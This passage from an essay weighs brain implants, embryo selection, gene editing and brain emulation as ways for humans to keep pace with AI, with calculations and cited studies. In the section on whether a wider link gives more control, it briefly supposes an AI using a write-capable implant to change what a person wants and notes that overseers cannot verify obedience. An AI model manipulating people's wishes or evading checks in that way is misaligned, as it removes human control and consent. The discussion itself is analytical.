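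None of this settles what happens above normal speeds, because every speech patient is still below them. As implants improve, patients should pass 160 words a minute and keep accelerating if the link is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is instead making the next decision, they should level off near the speed of healthy speakers, however many electrodes they have. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly expect the second outcome, with a very advanced Neuralink working about as fast as a phone call. Paradromics disputes their figure of 10 bits per second, but concedes that accepting it would undermine the idea that interfaces let people transcend their limits.

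Software that guesses what the user wants could get round part of the problem. If an implant detects which of three suggested replies a person prefers before they have consciously picked one, the person can skip a step. Jiang counts this as a real gain. But a brain also contains words the person considered and rejected, and actions they prepared and then cancelled. The deeper an implant reads, the more of these it picks up, and the more the person has to confirm or discard. Strasser, in *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use*, similarly doubts that even perfect hardware could decode a thought straight into a finished picture or piece of music.

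The same problem affects Pugnet's hope that AI could learn people's values from their brains. Someone on a diet may react more strongly to cake than to salad, and an AI that learned only from the reaction would get the person's wishes backwards. It would need to know which reactions the person endorses, and the usual way to find out is to ask.

### Does a wider link give more control?

Pugnet's main concern is influence, and there he has identified a real problem. An AI can produce far more decisions in an hour than a person can review. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a simple model to argue that an interface can't solve it. Let Φ be the brain's own processing capacity. Kitamura assumes that any processing which decides whether consent is valid has to happen in the brain. The machine can do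 as much work as it likes, but the information that passes between machine and brain, I, must itself go through the brain, so I ≤ Φ. The amount a person can genuinely consent to depends on Φ and I, and increases with both:

C = g(Φ, I) ≤ g(Φ, Φ).

The right-hand side doesn't include the machine's power, so genuine consent stays under a fixed ceiling however good the AI gets and however many electrodes connect it to the person. In Kitamura's scenario, AI improves exponentially and eventually passes that ceiling.

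The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and someone who regards the implant as part of the person will reject the assumption. But the model does show a tradeoff between speed and control that talk of merging tends to hide. The pair can go faster than the brain can judge only if the machine does some of the judging, and then it is less clear that the person is in control. A link that can write to the brain as well as read from it makes this worse, since an AI could use it to change what the person wants.

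The model also leaves out how much processing good control requires. The hospital's trustees need only a few words to order that children come first, and they can type those on an ordinary keyboard. But they have no way to know whether the system is obeying, and a faster link to it wouldn't give them one.

Torres asks who would own the machines that people merged with, and who would get the chance to merge. The article is mainly about uploaded minds, but the same questions apply to implants. A company that supplies an implant, and can update or withdraw it, has power over its users that a keyboard maker doesn't have.

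### What screens already do

Getting information into the brain faster might help more than getting it out faster. Suppose 15 of the manager's 25 minutes of deciding are spent looking things up and reading the answers. If an implant could make her understand the answers instantly, with no need to read them, the whole job would take 15 minutes instead of 30. Much of the excitement about merging with AI depends on this possibility.

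*If Anyone Builds It* replies that screens are already a technology for pumping the internet into people's brains. If each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's device could write as much as a single cone cell in the eye transmits, the implant would deliver around 276,000 bits per second, roughly a six-thousandth of what one eye does. People read at only 28 to 45 bits per second, so the speed of delivery to the brain is not what limits them.

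To improve on reading, an implant would have to do the work that comes after seeing the words, connecting each new fact to what the person already knows and believes. That requires knowing how a brain stores beliefs, which nobody does. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* answers that software can learn the mapping between brain activity and beliefs, as it has for speech. Researchers have given this some support by reconstructing the rough meaning of sentences that people heard or imagined. But speech is unusually easy to decode, because English has only 39 sounds and researchers can tell a patient exactly which sentence to attempt, so they always know what the decoder should have produced. Beliefs have no comparable set of units. To write a belief into the brain, a device would also have to reproduce the pattern in the right neurons.

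Physical skills are harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The copied pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, and that fit develops through practice. An implant that gave better feedback might shorten the practice. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be transferred to the brain directly.

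The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary, he thought implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence because they carry serious health risks, our natural ways of getting information in and out are hard to beat, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

The health risks of brain implants are easier to justify for patients than for healthy people. If an operation caused lasting harm to one person in a hundred, someone who can barely communicate might well accept that risk to gain a voice, but a healthy person would be taking it for a device slower than speaking. Safety evidence is also accumulating slowly. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and its speech trial will enrol about six people and mainly measure harm in the first year. The hardware can also partly fail. Popular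 Science reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes in Noland Arbaugh's implant were working, although engineers still achieved a record cursor speed with them.

Bostrom's reasons for expecting little enhancement from brain implants still stand. Since he wrote his book, implants have decoded speech at 50 words a minute and improved far more than a reader might have expected, but these advances restore abilities, which he never doubted was possible.

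### Linking brain areas, or two brains

Most of these objections apply to a link between a person and a machine. Another idea is to connect parts of one brain to each other, or one person's brain to another's. Since people with shorter paths between brain areas tend to have higher IQs, extra connections might help a person think, even if they didn't speed up the brain's output.

Jiang's argument doesn't rule this out. It concerns what a person can choose and confirm, but people don't need to choose or confirm most of the signals that pass between brain areas, such as those from the visual cortex to the areas that recognise faces. An artificial link could in principle carry a great many such signals.

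Current brain implants have fewer than ten thousand connections, and Benson-Tilsen, who advocates strong amplification, guesses that a useful link would need more than a million. A million would not be excessive for a brain, whose two halves communicate through about 200 million axons. Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million takes ten doublings, which would take 30 years if the number doubled every three years. Trials in healthy people would come after that.

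Inserting electrodes also damages neurons, so surgeons can't simply insert a thousand times as many of the present kind. They would need much finer electrodes, or some way to reach neurons without piercing the tissue. Otherwise the damage might outweigh the benefit of the new connections. Faster wires alone wouldn't help much either, because the neurons at each end would be as slow as before.

Bostrom raised another problem with linking two people's brains. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, and there is no standard format to translate into. Language solves this by having both people learn the same words, but it carries only about 13 bits per second. Brains do learn to use new signals, so two linked brains might learn to understand each other as a child learns to see, without anyone having to decode the signals. But a child takes years to learn to see and has a brain built for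 it. An adult might learn to feel a few new sensations from a partner's brain without ever being able to share an idea.

If linking people's brains through computers worked, groups could gain a lot. Research teams spend much of their time explaining things to one another, and organisations have become more capable when communication improved. But AI systems can already copy a trained skill in full from one machine to another, so linked humans would be catching up with them in this respect.

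### What would count as enhancement

If a healthy volunteer with a brain implant typed faster by thought than by hand, that would show little about whether the implant had increased their intelligence. A test of that would have to compare the implant with the best tools that need no surgery, including speech recognition and AI assistants. It would also have to use tasks where thinking is the hard part, such as finding the fault in a proof or learning a new field well enough to answer questions on it a month later.

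One advantage of implants for such a test is that researchers can switch them off. Volunteers could work on similar problems on different days, with the enhancing function switched on or off at random, and neither they nor the examiners would know which until the end. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to give the volunteers equal practice and the same AI help in both conditions. Otherwise, the AI inside the decoder might be doing the reasoning. A language model that completes sentences can help a patient communicate, but if it completes a volunteer's proof, the result shows only that the model can do proofs.

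To show convincingly that an implant speeds up output, a person would have to express content of their own choosing at 30 bits per second for an hour, more than twice the rate of conversation, and afterwards agree that they had meant all of it. To show strong amplification, volunteers would have to improve on problems they had never seen by as much as the difference between an average person and someone with an IQ of 130 or more. To show that people could still contribute, a volunteer using the implant with an AI would have to outperform the same AI working alone, and by a wider margin than a volunteer using a keyboard with that AI.

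## Raising intelligence through genes and other biology

Genes influence how a brain grows, whereas an implant adds equipment to a brain that has already grown. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* attributes more than 70 per cent of the differences in IQ between people to genetic variation. Researchers can find which genetic differences go with higher IQ by studying existing people, without understanding what the genes do. Implant designers have no comparable examples to copy. But the most powerful genetic methods work only on embryos, so they take decades to produce results.

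### Polygenic scores

No common genetic variant makes much difference to intelligence by itself. Thousands of them each add or subtract a tiny amount. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken a cognitive test, and estimate how much each extra copy of a variant changes the result. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

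Here x is the number of copies the person carries of a variant (0, 1 or 2), and β is that variant's estimated effect.

Researchers judge a score by how much of the variance in IQ it explains. A score that explains 12 per cent has a correlation with IQ of √0.12, or about 0.35. Two people whose scores are one standard deviation apart then differ by about 5 IQ points on average, although the person with the lower score often has the higher IQ.

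### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. Parents can have a few cells from each embryo tested and choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo depends on three numbers:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points.
2. The score explains 12 per cent of the variance among unrelated people. Embryos from the same parents differ less, with about half the variance, so the figure to use is 0.12/2.
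3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

Multiplying these together gives

15 × √(0.12/2) × 1.54 = 5.7 IQ points.

The table repeats the calculation for other scores and other numbers of embryos.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
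| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, put the typical yield of a treatment cycle at five viable embryos. With a score that explained about 4 per cent of the variance in IQ, they estimated a gain of 2.5 points.

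The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had given a much higher figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), 11.5 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. They assumed that the predictable differences between embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a genetic score that explains half of all variance in IQ, and no existing score comes close to that. Even with this high estimate, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

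The 5.7-point gain is also slightly too high. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a score built from unrelated people partly reflects the homes they grew up in. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't predict differences between them. The best recent scores keep about 88 per cent of their effect when researchers compare brothers and sisters, which cuts the gain to 5.0 points from ten embryos and 3.8 from five. Some transfers also fail, and if the best of five embryos doesn't lead to a birth, the second best offers less than 2 points.

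For any one family the result is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues' formula implies that, with a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, the range that should contain the child's IQ 95 times in 100 extends 28 points either side of the prediction. They also studied real families with up to 20 adult children, using a much better score for height that explained about a quarter of the variance. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 25 per cent of families. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen embryo would grow up smarter than a random sibling about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time without testing.

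A small average gain would matter more if everyone had it. If the whole population's IQ rose by 5 points, nearly three times as many people would score above 145. But most couples conceive without fertility treatment, and few would accept its hormones, surgery and expense for 5 points.

### What companies offer

Parents can already buy such predictions. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported in 2025 that the company Herasight was offering an IQ predictor worth 6 to 9 extra points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that in September 2026 Nucleus, a competitor, published an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

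That figure compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest. Parents without the scores wouldn't deliberately choose the lowest, so the fair comparison is with an average embryo. By Nucleus's own method, that gain is 7.2 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation, which gives a similar gain under the formula, 15 × √(0.19/2) × 1.54 = 7.1 points.

Some of the gap between 5 points and 7 may come from a correction for unreliable tests. Many genetic scores rely on a 13-question test that takes a few minutes. Luck affects the result, so someone who takes the test twice gets noticeably different marks, and no genetic score can predict that luck. Among siblings, a good recent genetic score has a correlation of 0.355 with test marks, which implies a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos. Researchers estimate that without this noise the correlation would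 be 0.456 and the gain 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable because parents want a smarter child, not a better mark on one short test, but it relies on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated that selecting among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this type would gain about 6 IQ points. He based the score's maximum accuracy on a study of siblings, in which common variants explained 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. Correcting for noise in the IQ test could raise that maximum above 20 per cent, so Nucleus's figure isn't impossible.

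Gusev also points out that one person's IQ changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart, so a couple has good reason not to expect to notice a 6-point gain. The gain would still be real, and random changes up and down average out over many children. His evidence about the scores themselves is more worrying. In one large study, the effects of variants in children correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this would mean that children with genes that make them smarter tend to have parents who make them less smart. Gusev instead suspects some unknown distortion in the data. If he is right, it could also affect the scores.

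The scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because they were built mostly with DNA from people of European ancestry. In one large American sample, a recent score kept about two thirds of its effect among African American children, which would cut the gain from 5 points to just over 3.

Comparisons of siblings support a modest average gain from embryo selection, so Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* goes too far when it puts Nucleus in "Theranos territory", after the company whose blood tests didn't work. Some of Nucleus's advertising is harder to defend. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data on embryo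 screening comes from modelling. Nobody has yet selected embryos for IQ and tested the resulting adults.

### Stronger methods and their missing steps

One round of selection can't deliver strong amplification (30 to 50 points), but several proposed methods might.

| Method | How it would work | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs and sperm from stem cells | A laboratory turns ordinary cells into eggs or sperm, so a couple can have hundreds of embryos | A safe way to make human eggs and sperm |
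| Repeated selection | Scientists select the best embryos, make eggs and sperm from their cells, cross them and select again | The same |
| Chromosome selection | Scientists assemble a genome from the parents' best chromosomes | A way to move chosen chromosomes into one cell that can develop normally |
| Editing | Scientists change many variants in one cell | Accurate editing at hundreds of places, and knowledge of which variants matter |

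Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight regards eggs and sperm made from stem cells as a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Using them only to produce more embryos to choose from would add just a few IQ points. Repeated selection would add more, because it fits several generations into a fraction of one childhood. If each round took six months and gained 5 points, six rounds would take three years and gain up to 30 points, or somewhat less as useful variation ran out. *Iterated embryo selection* gives a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm.

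Chromosome selection could achieve almost as much in one step. A parent has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on a random mixture of each pair. If scientists could always choose the better copy from each parent, the child's score would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average for that couple's children. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, that is about 20 IQ points. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that chromosomes are equal in size and passed on whole.

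Raising IQ substantially through gene editing would take many edits. Suppose that 10,000 genetic variants with equal effects cause all the differences in IQ, and that a person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. People would then have 5,000 better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Those 50 correspond to 15 IQ points, so each is worth 0.3 points, and a gain of 50 points would take about 170 successful edits. Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

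Editing also requires knowing which variants have an effect, because many variants in a polygenic score have none themselves and are only close to one that does. Selection can still use these markers, since selecting a whole chromosome includes the nearby variants, but editing only the marker changes nothing.

Benson-Tilsen thinks it will be fairly easy for scientists to make a cell with the right genes. He thinks the main bottleneck is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they mature in the body. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong ones, and an embryo made from it may fail to develop or become a sick child. Some methods might avoid the problem by taking chromosomes from natural eggs or sperm.

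### From ten standard deviations to 50 points

Benson-Tilsen estimates that the stronger methods could raise IQ by 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations. If a score explains at least one ninth of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ is at least √(1/9), or one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 standard deviations. He thinks scientists could raise a score that much for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once they can make cultured cells repeatedly shuffle and halve their chromosomes, as cells do when forming eggs and sperm.

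The arithmetic is right, but a gain of 50 points would bring an average child only to an IQ of 150, well short of the 205 he says humanity needs. To reach 205 with the same 10 standard deviations, the score would have to explain about half of the variance. If the present scores lose 12 per cent of their effect within families, the gain shrinks from 50 points to 44.

A larger doubt is whether the effects keep adding up. Only about one person in 10²³ would have a score 10 standard deviations above average by chance, so nobody has ever had one. The scores are calculated as if each variant adds the same amount regardless of the others. This works well among ordinary people, but it may fail in a brain with thousands of changes in the same direction. If each standard deviation of the score had its full effect up to 4 and half its effect after that, the gain would be 35 points instead of 50, which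 is still strong amplification.

Animal breeding partly supports the optimists. Farmers have bred chickens several times as heavy as their ancestors, far outside the original range, so large additive changes are possible. But those chickens also suffer from weak legs and hearts, because breeders selected for growth and accepted these problems.

The same genes could have side effects in people. Genetic studies have linked higher cognitive ability to a greater risk of autism and anorexia, but also to better health in several other respects. A weak link that hardly matters for ordinary selection could matter a great deal at 10 standard deviations. If a disorder affects 1 per cent of people and its underlying risk has a correlation of just 0.05 with the cognitive score, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's chance of the disorder to about 1.2 per cent. Raising the score by 10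 standard deviations would raise that chance to 3.4 per cent. Scientists could select against such risks at the same time, but only the known ones, and the gain in IQ would be smaller. Benson-Tilsen argues that the same methods could make children unusually healthy and sane.

Any large gain would also have to fit within the limits on energy, wiring and skull size. The first children would be an experiment, so a cautious programme would start with a gain of a few standard deviations and wait to see how the children developed, which would add years.

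### Hsu's and Pearce's hopes

The physicist Stephen Hsu, a founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, went much further in his essay *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014). He reasoned from a model like the one with 10,000 variants. A person with the better version of every variant would have 5,000 more of the better versions than average, a difference of 100 standard deviations. Hsu concluded that such a person might have an IQ above 1,000.

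This shows that natural variation contains far more possible combinations than people have ever had, but it is a poor prediction of what would happen. Height also depends on thousands of small genetic effects and has a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres, so the same arithmetic predicts people more than seven metres tall. Bones would fail long before that, and brains presumably have limits too. *SRG 4* summarises a more careful claim by Bostrom that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

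The philosopher David Pearce applies Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to people instead of machines. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he predicted that people would learn to rewrite their own genetic code and use each gain in intelligence to make further gains, eventually reaching superintelligence. He hopes they will also end suffering and have much richer feelings.

But each round of a biological explosion takes at least 20 years if the designers have to grow up first. AI developers release improved systems several times a year, so Pearce's process could keep pace in ability only if adults could rewrite their own brains.

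### Improving adult brains

Adults could benefit sooner, and they can consent. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adult brains is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would count as strong. But the obstacles are severe. The editing molecules must cross the barrier that protects the brain from most substances in the blood, then enter billions of cells. Edits would also come too late for genes that act only while the brain is growing.

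Editing tools also sometimes damage DNA. If each edit had a hypothetical one in 1,000 chance of harming a given cell, 200 edits would damage 18 per cent of cells, or about 15 billion neurons. Clinicians can discard a damaged embryo before transfer, but they can't replace a patient's damaged brain.

Another idea is to add neurons. Surgeons have transplanted cells into people with Parkinson's disease to replace some of the neurons the disease had destroyed. Benson-Tilsen suggests growing more than 100 million neurons and putting them into a healthy brain. A hundred million is only about one for every 860 a person already has, and the new cells would have to make useful connections. If long-distance wiring is what limits thinking, extra neurons in one place won't help much.

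Drugs and electrical stimulation have the advantage that researchers have actually measured their effects in healthy adults, and the effects are small:

- Stimulants. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in healthy adults. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. They found no reliable benefit from amphetamine.
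- Creatine. The essayist Gwern told the organisers of *SRG 4* that he wouldn't be surprised by a gain of 3 IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) later tested the supplement on 123 people for six weeks, and estimated gains equivalent to 1 IQ point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test. Neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance.
- Stimulation. Horvath and colleagues (2015) found no reliable effect on thinking from single sessions of weak direct current through the scalp. Grover and colleagues (2022) had more success with alternating current, which improved the memory of people over 65 for at least a month.

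A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points on an IQ scale, but most of these trials tested attention or memory, and being more alert doesn't make a person better at every kind of problem. The benefits also don't add up indefinitely. Benson-Tilsen dismisses nearly all such methods as "weaksauce".

Better living conditions have raised IQ scores more than any drug has. Average scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century. The causes are disputed, but better nutrition, less lead and smaller families may all have contributed. However, much of the world has already had these gains, and changes such as removing lead from petrol can be made only once.

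Benson-Tilsen also proposes looking for signalling molecules that would return an adult brain to a childlike state of learning. A few such molecules might control thousands of genes, as hormones do. He admits he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Childhood learning removes many long-distance connections in the brain, and a drug that brought back childlike learning might not restore them.

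### The wait for children to grow up

Suppose that a child from stem-cell eggs or sperm is born in 2033, as the forecasters expect, and that selection has added 50 IQ points, a generous assumption for a first attempt. Very gifted teenagers can do original work, so the child might contribute at 15, in 2048, but most such children would not do so until 2053 or later. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, and many of them expect it sooner.

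Changing the whole workforce would take far longer. If every child born from 2033 had the improvement, and people worked from 20 to 65, half of all workers would have it by about 2075. If one child in ten had it, the share would never pass 10 per cent. A small group might still make important discoveries, but that would not mean humanity as a whole was keeping pace.

Critics conclude that anyone who wants smarter humans in time should work on adults. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic selection would be almost useless if AI far more capable than people arrived within 15 years, but replies that adult methods are slow too. Each experiment takes months or years, and a volunteer's intelligence is hard to measure once they have practised on IQ tests. Since nobody knows what to change in an adult brain, scientists would need many experiments one after another, which he expects to take decades.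 For embryos, scientists can already learn from the billions of people born with different genes, and they can test most of the remaining cell biology quickly in dishes and animals. He says he would probably switch to adult methods if a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project existed.

He also argues that even a late solution has value. Suppose that dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and that sufficiently intelligent people could make the world safe. If they are ready in 40 years instead of 50, they prevent any disaster that would have come in between, and the chance of one is

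0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 5 per cent.

At 10 per cent a year, the benefit falls to 1 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, which is not extreme given how fast AI is improving, it falls below one in a million. The calculation also assumes that smarter people would succeed, and it leaves out the possibility that they would speed up AI. It is a reasonable case for research on embryos in case AI progresses slowly, but not a reason to expect that the children would keep pace with AI that improves as fast as it does now.

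His point about adult methods is fair, since none has shown a lasting gain of even 5 points in general thinking. But that doesn't shorten the time children need to grow up, and if both routes take decades, neither will be in time for a takeoff that is already under way.

### Ethics and law

Choosing among embryos raises different moral problems from editing one. A child who grows from a chosen embryo has little reason to complain about the choice, because that child would otherwise never have existed. But a mistake in editing an embryo harms a particular person, who couldn't consent. Repeated selection is somewhere in between, since it produces a child that the parents could never have conceived naturally.

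Some philosophers think parents have a duty to choose the child with the best prospects. Robert Sparrow, in *A not so new eugenics*, grants that anyone who judges actions only by their consequences can easily argue for enhancement. He objects that this reasoning ends up close to the older eugenics its supporters claim to have left behind. If there is a best kind of child, everyone has a reason to want the same kind, and parents' freedom to choose starts to look like an obligation. University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* notes that earlier eugenics movements ended in forced sterilisation and Nazi atrocities. Defenders answer that parents would now make the choice instead of the state. That difference is important, but parents would still face pressure to compete with other families. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies such as Herasight of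 increasing that pressure.

The cost of enhancement affects who gains influence, as well as whether access is fair. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. An advantage of 5 IQ points is small compared with what a rich family can buy in other ways, but an advantage of 50 points would not be, and it could create the kind of elite that worried Vinge.

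Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than it once was. In older surveys, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. In a more recent study of 1,467 Americans, 61 per cent were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits (Dolan 2026, *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*). When participants had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But people who want to avoid low IQ may not want to select for very high IQ, and those who say in a survey that they would screen embryos may not go through the treatment.

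The law varies by country and by method. American parents can buy IQ predictions, although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a service. Australian guidelines recommend embryo testing only to avoid serious genetic conditions, but some parents there send the genetic data abroad for analysis. Britain limits clinics to testing for serious conditions that its regulator has approved.

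Heritable editing faces much stronger barriers. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison in 2019 for producing the first babies with edited genes. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, Congress has used spending bills to stop the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials. Chromosome selection might escape some of these bans because it needn't alter any DNA sequence. Making the eggs and sperm from stem cells wouldn't help in Britain, where clinics may legally transfer only embryos made from eggs and sperm that came from a person's ovaries or testes.

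## Replacing the brain step by step

If living neurons put a low limit on thought, people could still exceed it by replacing them with something else. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) considers two ways to give up the biological brain, which he thinks people would probably have to do to match machines in the long run. They could replace its parts gradually, or scan it and run it as a whole brain emulation.

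Replacing only part of the brain would gain little speed. Suppose a thought takes 100 equal steps, one after another, and electronics does half of them instantly. The other 50 steps take as long as before, so the thought is only twice as fast. With 90 steps replaced, it is ten times as fast, and only a brain with hardly any living neurons left could think a thousand times faster.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report a similar argument about capacity in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who favours joining brains to computers, expects this to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, because the electronic part would eventually do nearly all the thinking. If the two parts start with equal capacity and the electronic part's capacity doubles every year, the living brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years.

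In the best-known version of gradual replacement, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a brain each month, which is 860 million neurons, or about 330 every second. Nobody has built such a robot. Emulation is also far from working, but it does have a research programme.

### Scan, interpret, simulate, check

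Emulating a brain would take four stages:

1. Scan. Scientists preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope.
2. Interpret. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Scientists then estimate how each neuron and connection behaves, ideally from recordings they made while the animal was alive.
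3. Simulate. A computer calculates how signals spread through the network and uses them to move a real or virtual body.
4. Check. Scientists compare the model with the living animal, including in situations they didn't use to build it.

The last stage requires more than a convincing performance. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which gives the right outputs, from an emulation, which gives them through the same internal process as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

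Scanning and tracing have advanced the most. The table gives the largest connectomes that show individual connections.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest part mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 in the whole body | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
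| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

The male fly's map, released in 2026, covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). In the human sample, people have so far fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping a brain's connections is falling fast. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting the tracing of a whole mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the entire mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million. AI can do most of the correcting, a swelling gel enlarges the tissue enough to make the connections visible under ordinary microscopes, and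 protein labels give each neuron its own colour.

The largest simulation already has as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The project is good evidence that computers can handle a network of that size, but it didn't copy anyone's brain.

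Flies provide a better test because their real wiring is known. In 2024 a group in Berkeley built a model of the whole fly brain that reproduced feeding and grooming, though they silenced most of the virtual brain to do it. After the male fly connectome came out, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly that played Beat Saber, a music game, had trained on a single track and couldn't play others.

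Checking is the least developed stage, because it needs recordings of neural activity in living animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to detect individual spikes.

### How neurons change

Emulation is attractive partly because it might work without a theory of intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare it to building a sturdy house by copying an existing one, which a person can do without understanding architecture. But the builder still has to know which details to copy, since a house with the right shape but the wrong concrete may stand at first and crack later.

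In a brain, the details that scientists understand least are the slow ones. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that researchers have some grasp of what a neuron does within one second, but that no one knows much about the processes that take longer than about five. Learning and memory depend on those. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum memo from 2026, sorts the changes by how long they take:

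| Time | What happens in the brain |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Neurons respond to their inputs |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Connections briefly strengthen or weaken |
| Minutes to hours | Connections change strength for longer |
| Days to weeks | Connections form and disappear |

Most models include only the first row. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls these models "frozen" and estimates that one might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The fly that the company Eon Systems put into a simulated body in March 2026 can walk and groom itself but can't form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A frozen emulation of a mathematician would lose track of a proof before finishing it, so it couldn't keep pace with AI in any useful sense.

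The slow changes are hard to study because imaging single connections under a microscope destroys the tissue, so scientists can't come back a week later to see how a connection has changed. They can follow neurons growing in a dish, though these may not behave as they would in a brain. The forum memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed.

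Small errors in these rules could change a person. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a bad night's sleep impairs memory, though both leave the wiring almost unchanged. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who has taken a strong drug for years.

Gradual replacement has the same problem. A device that imitates a neuron perfectly for an hour may still learn differently from that neuron over a month. By then, the robots in Chalmers's example would have replaced another 860 million neurons.

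### Would it come in time?

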